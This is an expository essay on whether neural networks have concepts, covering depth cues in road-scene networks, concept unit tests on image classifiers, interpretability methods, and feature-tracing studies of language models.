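The object's base is y pixels below the horizon, where y is 120 at 10 metres, 60 at 20 metres and 40 at 30 metres. If "far away" means more than 20 metres, a state that is active exactly when y is less than 60 will correctly classify every object on the road.

A hanging box causes an error in this state, as it did in the procedures that used the horizon. If the box is 10 metres in front of the car and its base is half a metre below the camera, y is 800 × 0.5 / 10, or 40 pixels, and the state becomes active, as it would for an object 30 metres away. A change in the camera's angle can also cause an error. If the front of the car dips by 2 degrees, everything moves up in the picture. The base of an object on the road 15 metres away moves from 80 pixels below the middle to about 52, and a system that still treated the middle as the horizon would place the object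 about 23 metres away.

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, found that real networks rely on this cue. They took four networks trained on road scenes and tested them on pictures with cars and other objects inserted at different heights and sizes. The networks' depth estimates depended on an object's vertical position, not its apparent size. Small changes in camera tilt also disturbed the estimates, because the networks only partly corrected for them.

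This does not show that the networks have a concept of height in the picture instead of distance. People also use height in a scene as a cue to distance, and a hanging box could fool a person who didn't notice the rope. Mistaking a cat for a skunk in poor light doesn't show that somebody lacks the concept of a cat. A person who sees the rope can change her mind about how far away the box is, even though its height in her view hasn't changed, because she treats height as evidence about distance. If a network's state would follow height in the picture whatever else the picture showed, there would be little reason to say that it had the human concept of distance.

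### Tests on networks that classify images

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) may be the first systematic attempt to turn a philosophical theory of concepts into tests for networks. It starts from conditions that Fodor set out in 1998. Concepts must apply to things in the world, different people must be able to share them, and they must be causes and effects in the mind. They must also be able to combine, so that "grey car" gets its meaning from "grey" and "car".

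Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A dax was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. Lovering and Pavlick then ran four tests on five image networks.

1. The network's answers should depend on the right visible features. All the networks did well, with about 98 per cent correct. When 99 per cent of the training pictures in each class had the same colour, the networks with earlier training on other images still scored about 75 per cent on pictures with other colours, where guessing would score 5.6 per cent.
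2. A detector for one feature should work in new combinations. Lovering and Pavlick trained probes to recognise a layout in some classes and tested them on others. Accuracy was around 75 per cent when the training pictures showed each layout in only one class, and higher when they showed it in several.
3. Removing one feature from the network's activity should leave the others readable. This largely succeeded.
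4. Removing a feature should also stop the network from using it. Without information about layout, it should no longer be able to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout. All five networks failed, because they went on distinguishing such classes far more often than chance.

The second test comes closest to Evans's requirement because it checks whether "horizontal" is the same state with ovals as with rectangles. The fourth result suggests that the networks did not use the states the probes had found. They may have recognised "horizontal ovals" as a single unit alongside the separate features. The removal method may also explain this result, because it deleted only information that a weighted sum can extract, and only in the most prominent direction, while deleting more damaged every feature.

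The networks also differed from people in how finely they distinguished the pictures. Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 people to classify them, and the majority answer was right only 63 per cent of the time, largely because people had trouble telling fuzzy edges from clean ones.

Even a network that passed all four tests would have shown only that it could combine features of a picture it was given. Fodor also required that a thinker be able to use a concept when nothing that fits it is present, as people do when they think "if it were raining" on a dry day. Lovering and Pavlick changed the networks' internal states while keeping the picture the same, but they regard this as only a first step towards testing for that ability.

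Räz doubts that the usual methods can identify which concept a network has. Some methods compare a unit's activity with a fixed list of concepts, so they can find only concepts on the list. Others let the experimenter define a concept by collecting examples. Freiesleben notes that if the basketballs in the examples are the only orange things in the collection, the method may find a state for "orange" instead of "basketball". An earlier version of Räz's paper, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), recommends using several imperfect methods and giving more weight to results on which they agree. This would help with faults peculiar to one method, but not if every method used photographs of cars on level roads, because a car's distance and its height in the picture would vary together in all of them.

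Freiesleben's own requirements are that part of a network should respond to instances of a concept, and that altering or removing that part should change how the network performs with the concept. He finds the evidence that single units meet them very weak. A well-known study from 2017 measured how well a unit's most active region of an image matched the region where people had marked an object:

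match = area of overlap / total area covered by either region.

The study counted a unit as a detector if the match exceeded 0.04. If the unit's region and the marked aeroplane each cover 100 pixels and share only 8, the match is 8 / 192, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a detector. In a follow-up, removing such units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8 per cent on average. These results count against the idea that single units represent concepts, but Freiesleben allows that a network might spread a concept over many units.

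Freiesleben thinks that networks probably also learn concepts that people don't use. Adding a pattern to a photograph of a panda, too faint for people to notice, can make a network classify the panda as a gibbon. Research from 2019 suggests that networks often rely on patterns that people ignore but that reliably predict the right answer in natural images, so such an error doesn't have to mean that the network has learned something useless. For example, a certain texture may be typical of sweaters. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use greatly outnumber those they do. A state that follows height in the picture may be one of the easier ones to recognise, because people can at least describe it.

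### What language models add

In writing, people can mention things that aren't present, suppose things that aren't true, and draw conclusions from them. Researchers can therefore test language models for abilities that they can't test for in an image classifier.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes studies from 2025 that traced the steps Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku takes from a prompt to an answer. The same internal features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the model put the answer into the right language. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyme word became active before it began the line that would end with that word, so they did not depend on the word already being in the text.

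In one of the studies, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active in an intermediate step before the model answered "Austin", even though the prompt did not mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The image networks of 2022 failed to produce this kind of result. It also resembles what Evans required, because the step from a state to its capital still worked when California replaced Texas.

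Models that have learned from their training text that A is B often fail to answer questions that require knowing that B is A. A person who can think the first can normally think the second. However, the same models can usually reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. They can therefore combine the concepts both ways, but often fail to retrieve what they learned in training. This failure is closer to a gap in Stich's inferential integration than to a violation of the Generality Constraint.

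*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions work from 2026 in which researchers trained language models to take in a network's activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Such a model is in effect a very powerful probe, so even if its answer correctly identifies a state as concerning distance, the network being studied may be unable to use that information in most of its reasoning.

Having a thought takes more than having a concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers should try to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. A feature for "far away" could be active when a model processes "the lighthouse is far away", "the lighthouse is not far away" and "suppose the lighthouse were far away". Finding the feature wouldn't show what the model represents as far away,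 or whether the model believes, denies or merely supposes that it is. Chalmers proposes the goal of "thought logging", or recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. To do this, researchers would have to find out how states that represent objects and properties combine, and what role the combination plays.

A depth network's distance estimates vary with real distances, but it cannot use them to reason about a journey, while a language model trained only on text can reason about journeys but receives no images of roads. A model that takes in both pictures and text would allow a direct test. An experimenter could find the state that varies with an object's distance in a picture, check it with hanging boxes and tilted cameras, and then change it as if the object had moved from 10 metres away to 30. If the state works as the human concept does, the model should now answer that a 20-metre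 rope is too short to reach the object and that the object is farther away than one in an earlier picture. If only its answer to "how far away is it?" changed, the state would be more like the variable that guided the robot's arm.
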